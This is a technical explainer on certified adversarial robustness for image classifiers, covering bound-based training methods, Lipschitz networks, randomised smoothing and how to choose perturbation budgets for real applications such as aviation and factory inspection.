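*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) shows that training with a tighter bound can produce a worse network in practice. It also proves that this could not happen with perfect optimisation, because a strictly tighter bounding method proves every case that a looser one proves. The experiments trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound. Each method's tightness was scored by how many images it could prove robust on an ordinary network across a range of budgets.

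| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest bound produced the best network. Even hBox, which is provably tighter than IBP, did worse.

One cause is that some tighter bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN, a linear relaxation, bounds each unstable ReLU from below with one of two lines, depending on whether the input range extends further below zero or above it. If the input b runs from −1 to 0.99, CROWN uses the line z ≥ 0, so the output z has a lower limit of 0. If a tiny weight change moves the range to −1 to 1.01, CROWN uses z ≥ b, and the limit drops to −1. Training follows the slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect such jumps. IBP has no choice of lines, so its bounds change smoothly enough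 for training to follow.

The other cause is sensitivity. The slopes of a linear relaxation depend on the weights of all earlier layers, so its bound can be a complicated function of the weights even where it is continuous. Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix these problems and found that improving one property often made another worse.

Training with IBP also tightens IBP's bounds on the finished network, according to evidence cited by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. This reduces accuracy, because a network can keep its intervals narrow by giving up useful features. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a well-tuned IBP network has a clean accuracy of only 48.5%. The loss is avoidable in principle, since networks that IBP can certify are able to approximate any continuous function, but training doesn't find the accurate ones.

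### Mixing attacks and bounds

The best recent methods for ordinary ReLU networks train on a value between the attacked margin and the IBP bound. They then leave it to branch and bound to complete the proofs after training. In the CC-IBP loss, the mixed margin is

m_mix = (1 − α) · m(x_adv) + α · m_IBP

Here x_adv is the image found by an attack, and m_IBP is the IBP lower bound on the margin. With several classes, the formula applies to the correct class's lead over every other class. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives plain IBP training. In the two-pixel example, α = 0.5 averages 0.1 and −0.1 to give a margin of 0.

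A very small α can have a large effect, because IBP bounds on a deep network can be very large in magnitude. If the bound is −1,000, an α of 0.01 lowers the mixed margin by 10.

Small-box training (SABR), introduced by Müller and colleagues, reaches a middle value by applying IBP to a box of radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1, instead of to the whole ball. It first runs PGD, then places the box around the attacked image, moving the box's centre back towards the original image just far enough to keep the box inside the ball.

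With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the attack on the two-pixel network finds (0.5, 0.3), so the centre of the small box moves back to (0.5, 0.35), where the margin is 0.2. IBP subtracts four times the box's radius of 0.05, which gives a bound of 0. The small box still contains the worst image, and its bound is closer to the true minimum margin of 0.1 than the full ball's bound of −0.1.

Shrinking the box can reduce the error more than proportionally. Suppose a ReLU's input interval is centred at −1. With a radius of 3, the input can reach 2, so the output ranges from 0 to 2. With a radius of 1.5, the input can reach only 0.5, so halving the radius makes the output interval a quarter as wide. Müller and colleagues prove that average interval widths also shrink more than proportionally when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, as they are in trained networks.

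The SABR and CC-IBP losses are not valid upper bounds on the worst-case loss, because SABR covers only a small part of the perturbation ball and CC-IBP gives the bound only part of the weight. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and certified accuracy has to be measured by running a verifier on the trained network.

### Learning from a teacher that nobody can certify

Adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy than certified ones, and De Palma uses them as teachers in his method, CC-Dist. The teacher and student have the same seven-layer architecture. CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the distance between the teacher's features (the values just before the last layer) on the clean image and the student's features under attack. The penalty mixes the student's attacked features with their IBP bounds, using the same α as the main loss.

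Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255 it raised clean accuracy by one percentage point and left certified accuracy about the same. The teacher for 2/255 was provably robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, so the student's provable robustness comes from the IBP part of its loss. Teachers trained only on clean images gave worse results.

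AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, instead trains the student so that its output probabilities on the attacked image match the teacher's on the clean one, and adds an IBP loss with weight α. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the student's logit for "cat" should exceed its logit for "dog" by ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes training smoother.

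In Melis and colleagues' comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.2% certified accuracy and CC-Dist reached 59.8%. But De Palma's original CC-Dist network reached 64.6%, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of teacher and the tuning, which Melis and colleagues acknowledge could narrow the gap.

### Certified accuracy by budget

The table gives the leading results from the 2026 papers. It also includes SortNet, an older, specialised kind of network described below, because it still has the best result at 8/255. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

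| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
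| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | Not given | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 32.30% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.17% | 17.87% | 13.96% |

For each network, the true share of images that meet the specification lies between the values in the last two columns. These values differ by at most 1.3 points on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and by about 3 to 6 points elsewhere. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy already allows for failures.

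Comparing each student with its teacher shows how much accuracy is lost to obtain the guarantee when the architecture is the same. At 8/255, the AD-CERT teacher has a robust accuracy of 41.99%, only 6 points above the student's certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 73.55%, almost 20 points above the student's. At 2/255, the gap between robust and certified accuracy is about 7 points, and the gap in clean accuracy is about 9. With this architecture, the larger budget therefore mainly widens the gap in clean accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack is slightly higher than its teacher's.

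At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is more than 30 points below the record of about 75% under attack. The gap is only partly due to the difficulty of proof, because the record networks are also much larger and train on far more data. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certifiable networks, reports that the 74% network of Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images. Nobody has shown that certified training would gain as much from the same resources.

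### Why the best settings change between 2/255 and 8/255

For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses α = 0.01 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. He also increases λ, which sets the size of SABR's small box, from 0.01 at the smaller budget to 0.7 at the larger one.

The likely reason is that a verifier can make up for looser bounds after training when the budget is small. At 2/255, relatively few ReLUs are unstable, and branch and bound can close a moderate gap between a loose bound and the true minimum. Training can therefore be aimed mainly at accuracy, with the IBP term used only to keep this gap manageable. At 8/255, the gap becomes too wide to close after training, so IBP alone must come close to verifying the network.

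The results of plain IBP fit this explanation. Its certified accuracy is 55.99% at 2/255, about 9 points below AD-CERT's, and 35.28% at 8/255, about half a point below. The mixed losses help most at budgets where branch and bound can certify more images.

Reducing α too far makes proofs fail. When Melis and colleagues lowered α in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, clean and robust accuracy kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The best α for certified accuracy is therefore just large enough to keep the network verifiable, and it grows with the budget.

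Distillation also helps less at 8/255, which De Palma attributes to the greater difference between teacher and student at this budget. A student that must keep its intervals narrow over a large ball may be unable to copy features that the teacher learned without this restriction.

### The problem with comparing single results

Kaulen and colleagues criticised the usual way of comparing these methods. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report only one combination of the two. A method can then appear better because its developers chose a different balance or spent more time tuning it.

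They instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. An automatic search adjusted the training budget, schedule and mixing weights together, with 300 trials per benchmark for each of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP mixes the attacked loss and the IBP loss.

Older methods improved a great deal. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best published results. SABR gained more than 1 point in both clean and certified accuracy, about as much as distillation added in De Palma's experiments. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, and plain IBP was among the best choices for high clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled.

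Another problem is that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did so for comparability, but they also repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images and got worse fronts in every case. Holding back a fifth of the training images for validation could explain part of the drop, but one would also expect a drop after no longer tuning on the test set. De Palma also tuned on the evaluation images, so the certified accuracies in the table are probably somewhat optimistic for new images, although each proof is still valid for its own image.

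Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. CC-Dist's 35.52% at 8/255 comes from the first of six runs, which averaged 35.05% with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.50 points. AD-CERT's lead of 0.32 points is well within that range. SortNet's lead of more than 4 points is much harder to explain by tuning or chance.

### Networks with built-in limits

An alternative to training an ordinary network for narrow bounds is to build one whose scores cannot change quickly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replace the usual weighted sum in each unit with an L-infinity distance:

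u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

The unit measures how far its input x is from a stored pattern w. If no input value changes by more than ε, the distance cannot change by more than ε. The same holds for every unit in the layer, so the next layer's inputs also change by at most ε. No class score can therefore change by more than ε, however many layers the network has. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm.

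This certifies robustness with one ordinary pass through the network. In the worst case, the correct class's score falls by ε and a rival's rises by ε, so the answer cannot change at any budget below half the margin between them. A margin above 16/255, or about 0.063, guarantees the answer at a budget of 8/255. The network cannot gain robustness by multiplying its scores by ten, because its units limit how fast the scores can change.

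The construction depends on using the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change in any one unit and so does not grow with the number of units. With Euclidean distances, each of 100 units could change by the full ε, giving the layer a total change of 10ε.

Training is difficult because the distance depends only on the input value furthest from its stored counterpart, so the gradient reaches only one weight at a time. Zhang and colleagues use smoother approximations of the gradient to spread the updates across more weights. With a small ordinary network on top, their network reached a certified accuracy of 35.42% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2021, about the same as the best ReLU networks in the 2026 table.

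SortNet extends the idea with units that sort their inputs by size and take a weighted sum in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value recovers the distance unit, while spreading it lets a unit use more of its inputs. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced SortNet, also gives a theoretical reason for such units, proving that standard Lipschitz networks cannot achieve good certified L-infinity robustness on some datasets of zeros and ones, whereas a two-layer distance network can represent any function on such data exactly.

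SortNet is ahead only at the larger CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is 56.94%, about 8 points below AD-CERT's, and on TinyImageNet at 1/255 it is 18.18%, 10 points below. This is probably because SortNet limits how quickly its scores can change everywhere and at every budget, while a ReLU network trained for a small budget can change quickly outside it and rely on branch and bound for the proof. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

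Extra training data helps SortNet somewhat. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) increased SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 from 40.39% to 41.78% by adding generated images. The gain is small given that the tests used 1 to 10 million images, compared with 50,000 in the original training set. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a more favourable estimate for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, about 5% more certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set.

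Most recent work on Lipschitz networks certifies robustness to perturbations bounded in Euclidean distance rather than L-infinity. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to 1 to 2 billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 points at a Euclidean radius of 1. These guarantees become much weaker when converted to L-infinity budgets, as do those from randomised smoothing.

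### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a network of any size without analysing its layers. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, not to the original network.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the most common class. As Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, explain, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

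R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5. The exact p is unknown, so the method estimates a cautious lower limit from samples, typically 10,000 to 100,000 per image. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a verifier's proof. The network usually also needs training on noisy images, because otherwise its answers vary too much.

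A Euclidean certificate of radius R covers an L-infinity ball of budget ε only if the whole L-infinity ball, which is a box, fits inside the Euclidean ball. With d pixel values, the corners of the box are ε√d from the centre, so the largest guaranteed L-infinity budget is R/√d. For CIFAR-10, where √d ≈ 55.4, a radius of 0.5 guarantees a budget of about 0.009, or 2.3/255. For 224-pixel ImageNet images, where √d ≈ 388, the same radius guarantees about 0.0013, or 0.33/255.

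| Euclidean radius R | L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity budget on 224-pixel ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 1.5 | 6.9/255 | 0.99/255 |
| 2.0 | 9.2/255 | 1.31/255 |

On ImageNet, the budgets in the first three rows are smaller than one brightness step, so they give no L-infinity protection against an adversary who must submit an 8-bit image. Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1.

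*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) uses smoothing and reports a certified accuracy of 12.5% on CIFAR-10 at R = 2.0, which converts to 9.2/255. SortNet certifies more than three times as many images at a slightly smaller budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, the same paper reports 32.7% at R = 1.5, or just under 1/255. That is more than twice CC-Dist's 13.96% on ImageNet64 at 1/255, although the images differ in size and the smoothing certificate is only probabilistic. Smoothing may be the stronger method for large images and very small budgets, even after the conversion.

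### Could different noise remove the limit?

Changing the noise distribution cannot remove the factor √d, so the factor is not just a result of using a Euclidean certificate for an L-infinity ball. Suppose the network classifies images by their average brightness, and the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation σ = 0.5. Averaging 3,072 pixel values reduces this to 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009. An adversary who raises every pixel value by 8/255 shifts the average by 0.031, or about 3.5 standard deviations, which is enough to reverse nearly every vote. To hide this shift, the noise in each pixel value would have to grow in proportion to ε√d.

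Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a general version. If a noise distribution guarantees robustness at budget ε for every possible network, then for 99% of pixel values the average squared noise must be at least of order

d · ε² · (1 − δ)/δ²

Here δ is the gap between the scores of the two leading classes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ε√d is 1.74, and at 4/255 on 224-pixel ImageNet it is 6.1. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise of this size, ignoring constant factors, hides the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly concludes that, when noise is drawn independently for each pixel value, no distribution scales much better with d than a Gaussian.

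The theorem of Blum and colleagues applies to guarantees that must hold for any underlying network. A certificate that also used information about the particular network, such as a bound on how much its output changes with average brightness, could avoid the theorem's limit, but it would lose the main advantage of smoothing, which is that it requires no analysis of the network.

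## How should a budget be chosen for a particular application?

A budget should cover the changes that images will undergo in the application, such as sensor noise or an attacker's edits. It should also be small enough that every image in the ball has the same correct label. Some important changes, such as camera rotation, fall outside any small L-infinity ball, so it helps to check whether the ball is the right requirement before choosing its size.

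### What the ball leaves out

People hardly notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel. Yet for most images this is a large change in the L-infinity norm and in every similar norm, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out. Their main objection concerns security. In well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers face such a restriction, and sorted the cases they found by what the attacker may submit:

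| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with an undetectable change | No convincing case found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks normal to a bystander | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Advertising spam in an image |
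| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Most of these attackers have no reason to keep every pixel value within 8 steps of an original. Viewers of an illegal stream will accept a cropped picture, and a spammer designs the image from scratch. Even the standard example of an altered stop sign is a poor fit for the L-infinity ball, because someone who wants cars to miss the sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag.

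An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier because it lowers clean accuracy. A defended network misclassifies about one unaltered CIFAR-10 image in eight, compared with about one in 20 for a similar undefended network, according to Bunzel's averages.

To show how little the L-infinity ball covers, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with a budget of 0.3. They changed the background by any amount but left the digit and a narrow border around it unchanged. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack needed no knowledge of the network and typically fooled it within six tries.

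### Robustness to other kinds of change

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* tested the same MNIST network with an attack that keeps the sum of all the changes small but lets single pixels change completely. The researchers generated the images using three undefended networks, then tested them on the robust one. At one setting, the attack fooled the robust network on 99.6% of 1,000 images, with an average change of 0.07 per pixel. PGD needed a budget of 0.8 and an average change of 0.35 per pixel for about the same success. The paper describes the visual distortion as minimal, but this is based on the researchers' own inspection of images from a weaker setting that succeeded 39.9% of the time.

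Results on photographs are similar. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked ImageNet-100 networks with L-infinity changes, Euclidean changes, small spatial distortions, recolouring and changes to JPEG coefficients. Under whichever of the five attacks worked best, a network trained on L-infinity attacks classified only 0.5% of images correctly, and one trained on Euclidean attacks classified 12.3% correctly.

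Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that some pairs of requirements conflict. They use the example from Tsipras and colleagues. It has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and, say, 10,000 weak features that each average 0.03 in the label's direction. One attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06, and the other may change any features by a total of at most 2.

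The second attacker can use its whole allowance to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1. Examples of class +1 then have a strong feature that usually equals −1 and weak features that average 0.03. The first attacker can take examples of class −1, whose strong feature already usually equals −1, and shift the average of their weak features from −0.03 to 0.03. The two groups now have the same distribution but different labels, so any increase in a classifier's accuracy on one group lowers its accuracy on the other by the same amount. Its average error over the two attackers is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

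A similar proof covers L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier that relies on this feature can fail when the feature moves, while one that ignores it is vulnerable to L-infinity attacks.

Real networks are less extreme than these examples. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on several kinds of attack at once were usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on each kind separately. On MNIST, however, a network trained against three norms reached only about 50% accuracy. An application that needs several kinds of robustness needs a specification and tests for each one, and a larger L-infinity budget is a poor substitute for them.

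### The case for keeping the ball

Gilmer and colleagues also explain why the ball became popular. It provides labels for infinitely many new images, since every image close enough to a labelled one inherits its label, and researchers can test robustness within it automatically. Goodfellow, a co-author, had meant it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that this has not happened, because the best defences optimise for the test itself.

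Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much ordinary errors matter. They argue that any defence that raises the error rate on unaltered images should count as less secure unless attackers' capabilities are known. He replies that errors an attacker can easily find and repeat may be worse than more frequent but unpredictable errors. The choice then depends on how often attacks occur. For one pair of published networks, the robust one was preferable if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

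Another defence of the L-infinity ball is that it sets a minimum requirement, since a classifier that fails when pixel values change by one step will probably also fail in rain or with a new camera. This is reasonable if the budget is small enough that changes within it occur in practice, but passing the test is not evidence that the classifier works in rain.

Training for robustness within the L-infinity ball can also improve accuracy on images outside it. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks at a budget of 4/255 on five sets of medical images and tested them on copies damaged by noise, blur, altered contrast and similar changes. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on damaged images from 24.9% to 45.8% for tissue slides and from 27.7% to 60.9% for retinal scans, but lowered accuracy on undamaged images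 from 88.6% to 76.1% for tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% for retinal scans. Chest X-rays were the exception, with no gain on damaged images. Mouton and colleagues say that training ordinary networks on damaged images could narrow the gap, but they did not test this. The benefit also depends on the budget, since Sridhar and colleagues found that accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images declined as the training budget grew.

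### Pixel precision and sensor error

The precision of an 8-bit image file justifies a budget of up to about 1/255. A scanner that records 12 bits per pixel distinguishes 4,096 levels, so its precision justifies a budget only about one-sixteenth as large.

Measured sensor error can justify a larger budget. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) treats the budget as a contract between two teams. One team proves that the network's answer does not change for input errors up to ε, and the other builds sensors whose error stays within ε. Neither team needs to know the details of the other's work. The guarantee fails if a sensor ages or overheats and its error exceeds ε. The paper also notes that such budgets generally do not cover rotation or scaling.

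The L-infinity norm is a poor fit for sensor error because the budget must cover the largest error in any pixel. A single stuck pixel may be off by the full brightness range, which would require a budget of 1 even if every other pixel were correct. JPEG compression likewise changes most pixel values slightly and a few near sharp edges much more. A limit on the number of altered pixels suits stuck pixels better, and *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for such requirements.

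Engineers should measure the error at the point where the specification applies. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) describes an aviation classifier that receives 32 × 32 images made from 224 × 224 crops. If the reduction averages each block of 49 pixels, independent noise in the crop becomes seven times smaller before it reaches the network.

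This prototype, developed at Airbus, labels objects near a taxiing aircraft as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. The researchers ran a verifier on the 1,145 test images that the prototype classified correctly, with noise budgets of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, or about 13/255 to 51/255. All four are larger than the usual 8/255. They combined the noise with brightness shifts of up to 0.5, which raise or lower every pixel value equally. They discuss thermal noise and low light as causes of such changes, but give no measurement to explain the values they chose.

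Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness. Part of this difference follows from the definitions. A brightness shift of up to 0.1 has one free number, while the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 has 1,024. The ball also contains all the shifted images, so no classifier can do better on noise than on brightness at the same value. The comparison would be more informative if it used the noise and brightness changes that the aircraft's camera produces.

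Physical units make such a comparison much easier. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) verify networks against camera movements specified in degrees and metres. They calculate how each pixel value of a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway, changes as the camera moves, and bound these changes above and below with linear functions that a verifier can use. A large enough L-infinity ball might contain the same images, but nearly all the others in it would be images that no camera movement could produce, and proofs would fail because of them.

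Researchers studied a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible and that had not been trained for robustness. They proved that its answer stays the same on 16% of test images when the camera moves by up to 10 cm, and on 1% when it turns by up to 1°. An engineer can compare these limits with the tolerances of a camera mount, which is hardly possible with a pixel budget of 8/255. *DeepCert* (2021) similarly recommends verifying changes that matter in context, since changes that are small in a norm are not always meaningful.

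### Attackers, experts and proofs

Where there is an attacker, the budget should reflect what that attacker can alter. This approach works best when something outside the classifier limits the change, such as a person who would reject visibly altered images. The visibility studies described earlier can then help set its value. The resulting guarantee covers only changes within the budget, and an attacker who can choose a different photograph, add a sticker or crop the image does not need to stay within it.

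Domain experts can set an upper limit on the budget by judging how large a perturbation must be before the original label is no longer correct. Their judgment matters especially in medicine, where a small mark may decide the diagnosis. Mouton and colleagues used 4/255 because it is common for image data, citing RobustBench. They assumed that a radiologist would see no change in the altered images, but did not ask radiologists to judge them.

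The same budget of 4/255 can also correspond to very different physical changes. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, and software maps a chosen range of these to the scale from black to white. If the range is 400 units wide, a budget of 4/255 is about 6 units. If it is 1,500 units wide, the same budget is about 24. A radiologist could say whether a difference of 6 or 24 units matters for a given diagnosis. Using that judgement to set the budget avoids requiring the classifier to keep its answer when the correct diagnosis has changed, but it isn't evidence that changes of this size will occur.

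One can also start from the largest budget that a verifier can prove, as Bosman and colleagues do when they search for the boundary between proofs and counterexamples. The guarantee is valid, but its size depends on the network and the verifier rather than the application. *VerifIoU* (2024) gives an example from aircraft landing, where one network finds the runway and another locates its four corners. One network could tolerate white noise of 0.0002 and the other only 0.00000001, so the whole system was guaranteed only at the smaller value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1/400,000 of an 8-bit brightness step, far less than any camera's noise.

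These justifications serve different purposes, so the budgets they suggest should not be averaged. Sensor error and the attacker's abilities determine the minimum budget, and the experts' judgement determines the maximum. The verifier shows whether a particular network is robust within the chosen budget.

### Standards and aviation rules

*Assessment of the robustness of neural networks, Part 2* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. Its table of contents begins with the "domain", the inputs that a claim covers, and then lists criteria for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. In these terms, the L-infinity specification is a stability requirement whose domain is the ball. The summary and table of contents mention no particular budget, which is sensible because the standard covers neural networks in general.

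EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published guidance on machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. According to Elboher and colleagues, EASA regards verification of neural networks as a likely way to meet its requirements, but notes that current methods are limited in the size of network they can handle and the properties they can express. EASA also lists areas where research is still needed to find practical ways to show compliance, and set up a project called MLEAP to recommend methods and tools.

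This guidance is now turning into regulation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as a general framework that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to individual fields of aviation. Durand and colleagues argue that guarantees for regulated uses must hold under foreseeable operating conditions. Robustness at a budget copied from RobustBench cannot show this without evidence about the images the system will receive.

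### A hypothetical inspection camera

In this hypothetical example, a factory uses a classifier to sort metal plates into "sound" and "cracked". The images are 64 × 64 pixels in 8-bit greyscale, and nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

The engineers photograph the same plates repeatedly. Between two photographs of a plate, the difference at each pixel has a standard deviation of 1 step. Most differences are therefore below 1 step, but the budget has to cover the largest of all 4,096. If the differences are independent and follow a bell curve, covering all of them 99.9% of the time takes 5.2 steps. Slow changes in the lamp add at most 0.8 steps, so the total budget is 6 steps, or 6/255.

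The inspectors call a dark line a crack if it is at least 6 steps of 1/255 darker than the metal around it, and the faintest real cracks are 12 steps darker. Changing each pixel by up to ε steps can brighten a crack and darken its surroundings, reducing the contrast by up to 2ε. It can also draw a line on a sound plate that is up to 2ε darker than its surroundings. The labels "crack" and "sound" both stay correct only while 2ε is less than 6, so the budget has to be below 3/255.

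Finally, a verifier proves the specification for 85% of test plates at 1/255, 70% at 2/255 and 15% at 3/255.

| Basis | Budget |
|---|---|
| Covering sensor error and lamp changes | At least 6/255 |
| Keeping the inspectors' labels correct | Below 3/255 |
| Proving most test plates robust | Up to 2/255 |

No budget meets all three requirements. At 6/255, a perturbation could add a line as dark as a real crack to the image of a sound plate, and the specification would require the network to still classify the plate as sound. The usual 8/255 would allow an even darker line. At 2/255 the proofs succeed, but they do not cover the camera's noise.

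The conflict arises because the ball allows noise to shift every pixel of a crack in the direction that hides it. Independent noise changes the average brightness of a 30-pixel crack by only about 0.2 steps. The engineers can improve the specification by giving the lamp its own brightness range, as Elboher and colleagues do, since a uniform shift leaves the contrast of a crack unchanged. They can also improve the camera's output by averaging eight photographs of each plate without rounding the result, which divides the noise by √8 and reduces the budget required for it from 5.2 steps to 1.8.

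A budget of 2/255 plus a brightness range of 0.8 steps now covers the measured error and keeps the labels correct. The engineers still have to repeat the proofs with the brightness range included. Plates without a proof could go to an inspector.

### Reporting a range of budgets

Even a well-justified budget may change when someone replaces the camera or uses the classifier elsewhere. Reporting results at several budgets lets the new user find the relevant figure. A single figure can also mislead readers about how quickly a guarantee disappears as the budget grows. For an MNIST network, Durand and colleagues proved 76% of images robust to rotations of up to 1°, 57% for 3°, 25% for 5° and none for 10°.

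A range of budgets also allows a better estimate of accuracy when errors vary in size. Suppose certified accuracy is 80% at 1/255 and 50% at 4/255. If nine photographs in ten have errors within 1/255 and the rest have errors within 4/255, at least 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% of answers should be correct, provided that large errors are no more common on difficult images. Using the 4/255 figure alone would give a lower bound of only 50%.

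When two kinds of change occur together, the results form a grid instead of a curve. As with a single budget, a proof of robustness also covers smaller changes, and a counterexample also rules out robustness to larger ones. Elboher and colleagues used this to settle 59% of their cases without running the verifier.

### Different budgets for different images

A single budget for all images must be small enough for the image whose true label is easiest to change. In the plate example, a crack 40 steps darker than its surroundings would remain a crack under perturbations of up to 17/255, but the faint cracks limit the budget to under 3/255. If each image has its own budget, the budgets are consistent as long as the balls around differently labelled images do not overlap, so the budgets of any two such images must add up to less than the distance between them.

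A budget that depends on the class works well in tests, where the labels are known. It is hard to apply to a new plate, because nobody knows yet whether the plate has a crack or how strong the crack is. A budget that depends on the pixel avoids this problem. It could allow larger changes in textured areas and smaller ones in a clear sky, as in the images of Fernandez and colleagues. Verifiers can handle such a budget easily, because the ball is still a box and their input files already list separate limits for every pixel value.

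### Costs that differ by error

The cost table that Zhang and Evans propose also changes the specification. If C(y, j) is the harm of mistaking class y for class j, the requirement becomes

for every x′ in the ball, s(x′, y) > s(x′, j) for every class j with C(y, j) > 0

If the specification ignores harmless confusions, the network's capacity can be used to prevent the others. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, 19.9% of frog images could not be proven safe from being misclassified as "bird" after ordinary certified training. Training against this one confusion reduced the share to 1.2%, and the error on unaltered images also fell, from 31.8% to 27.9%.

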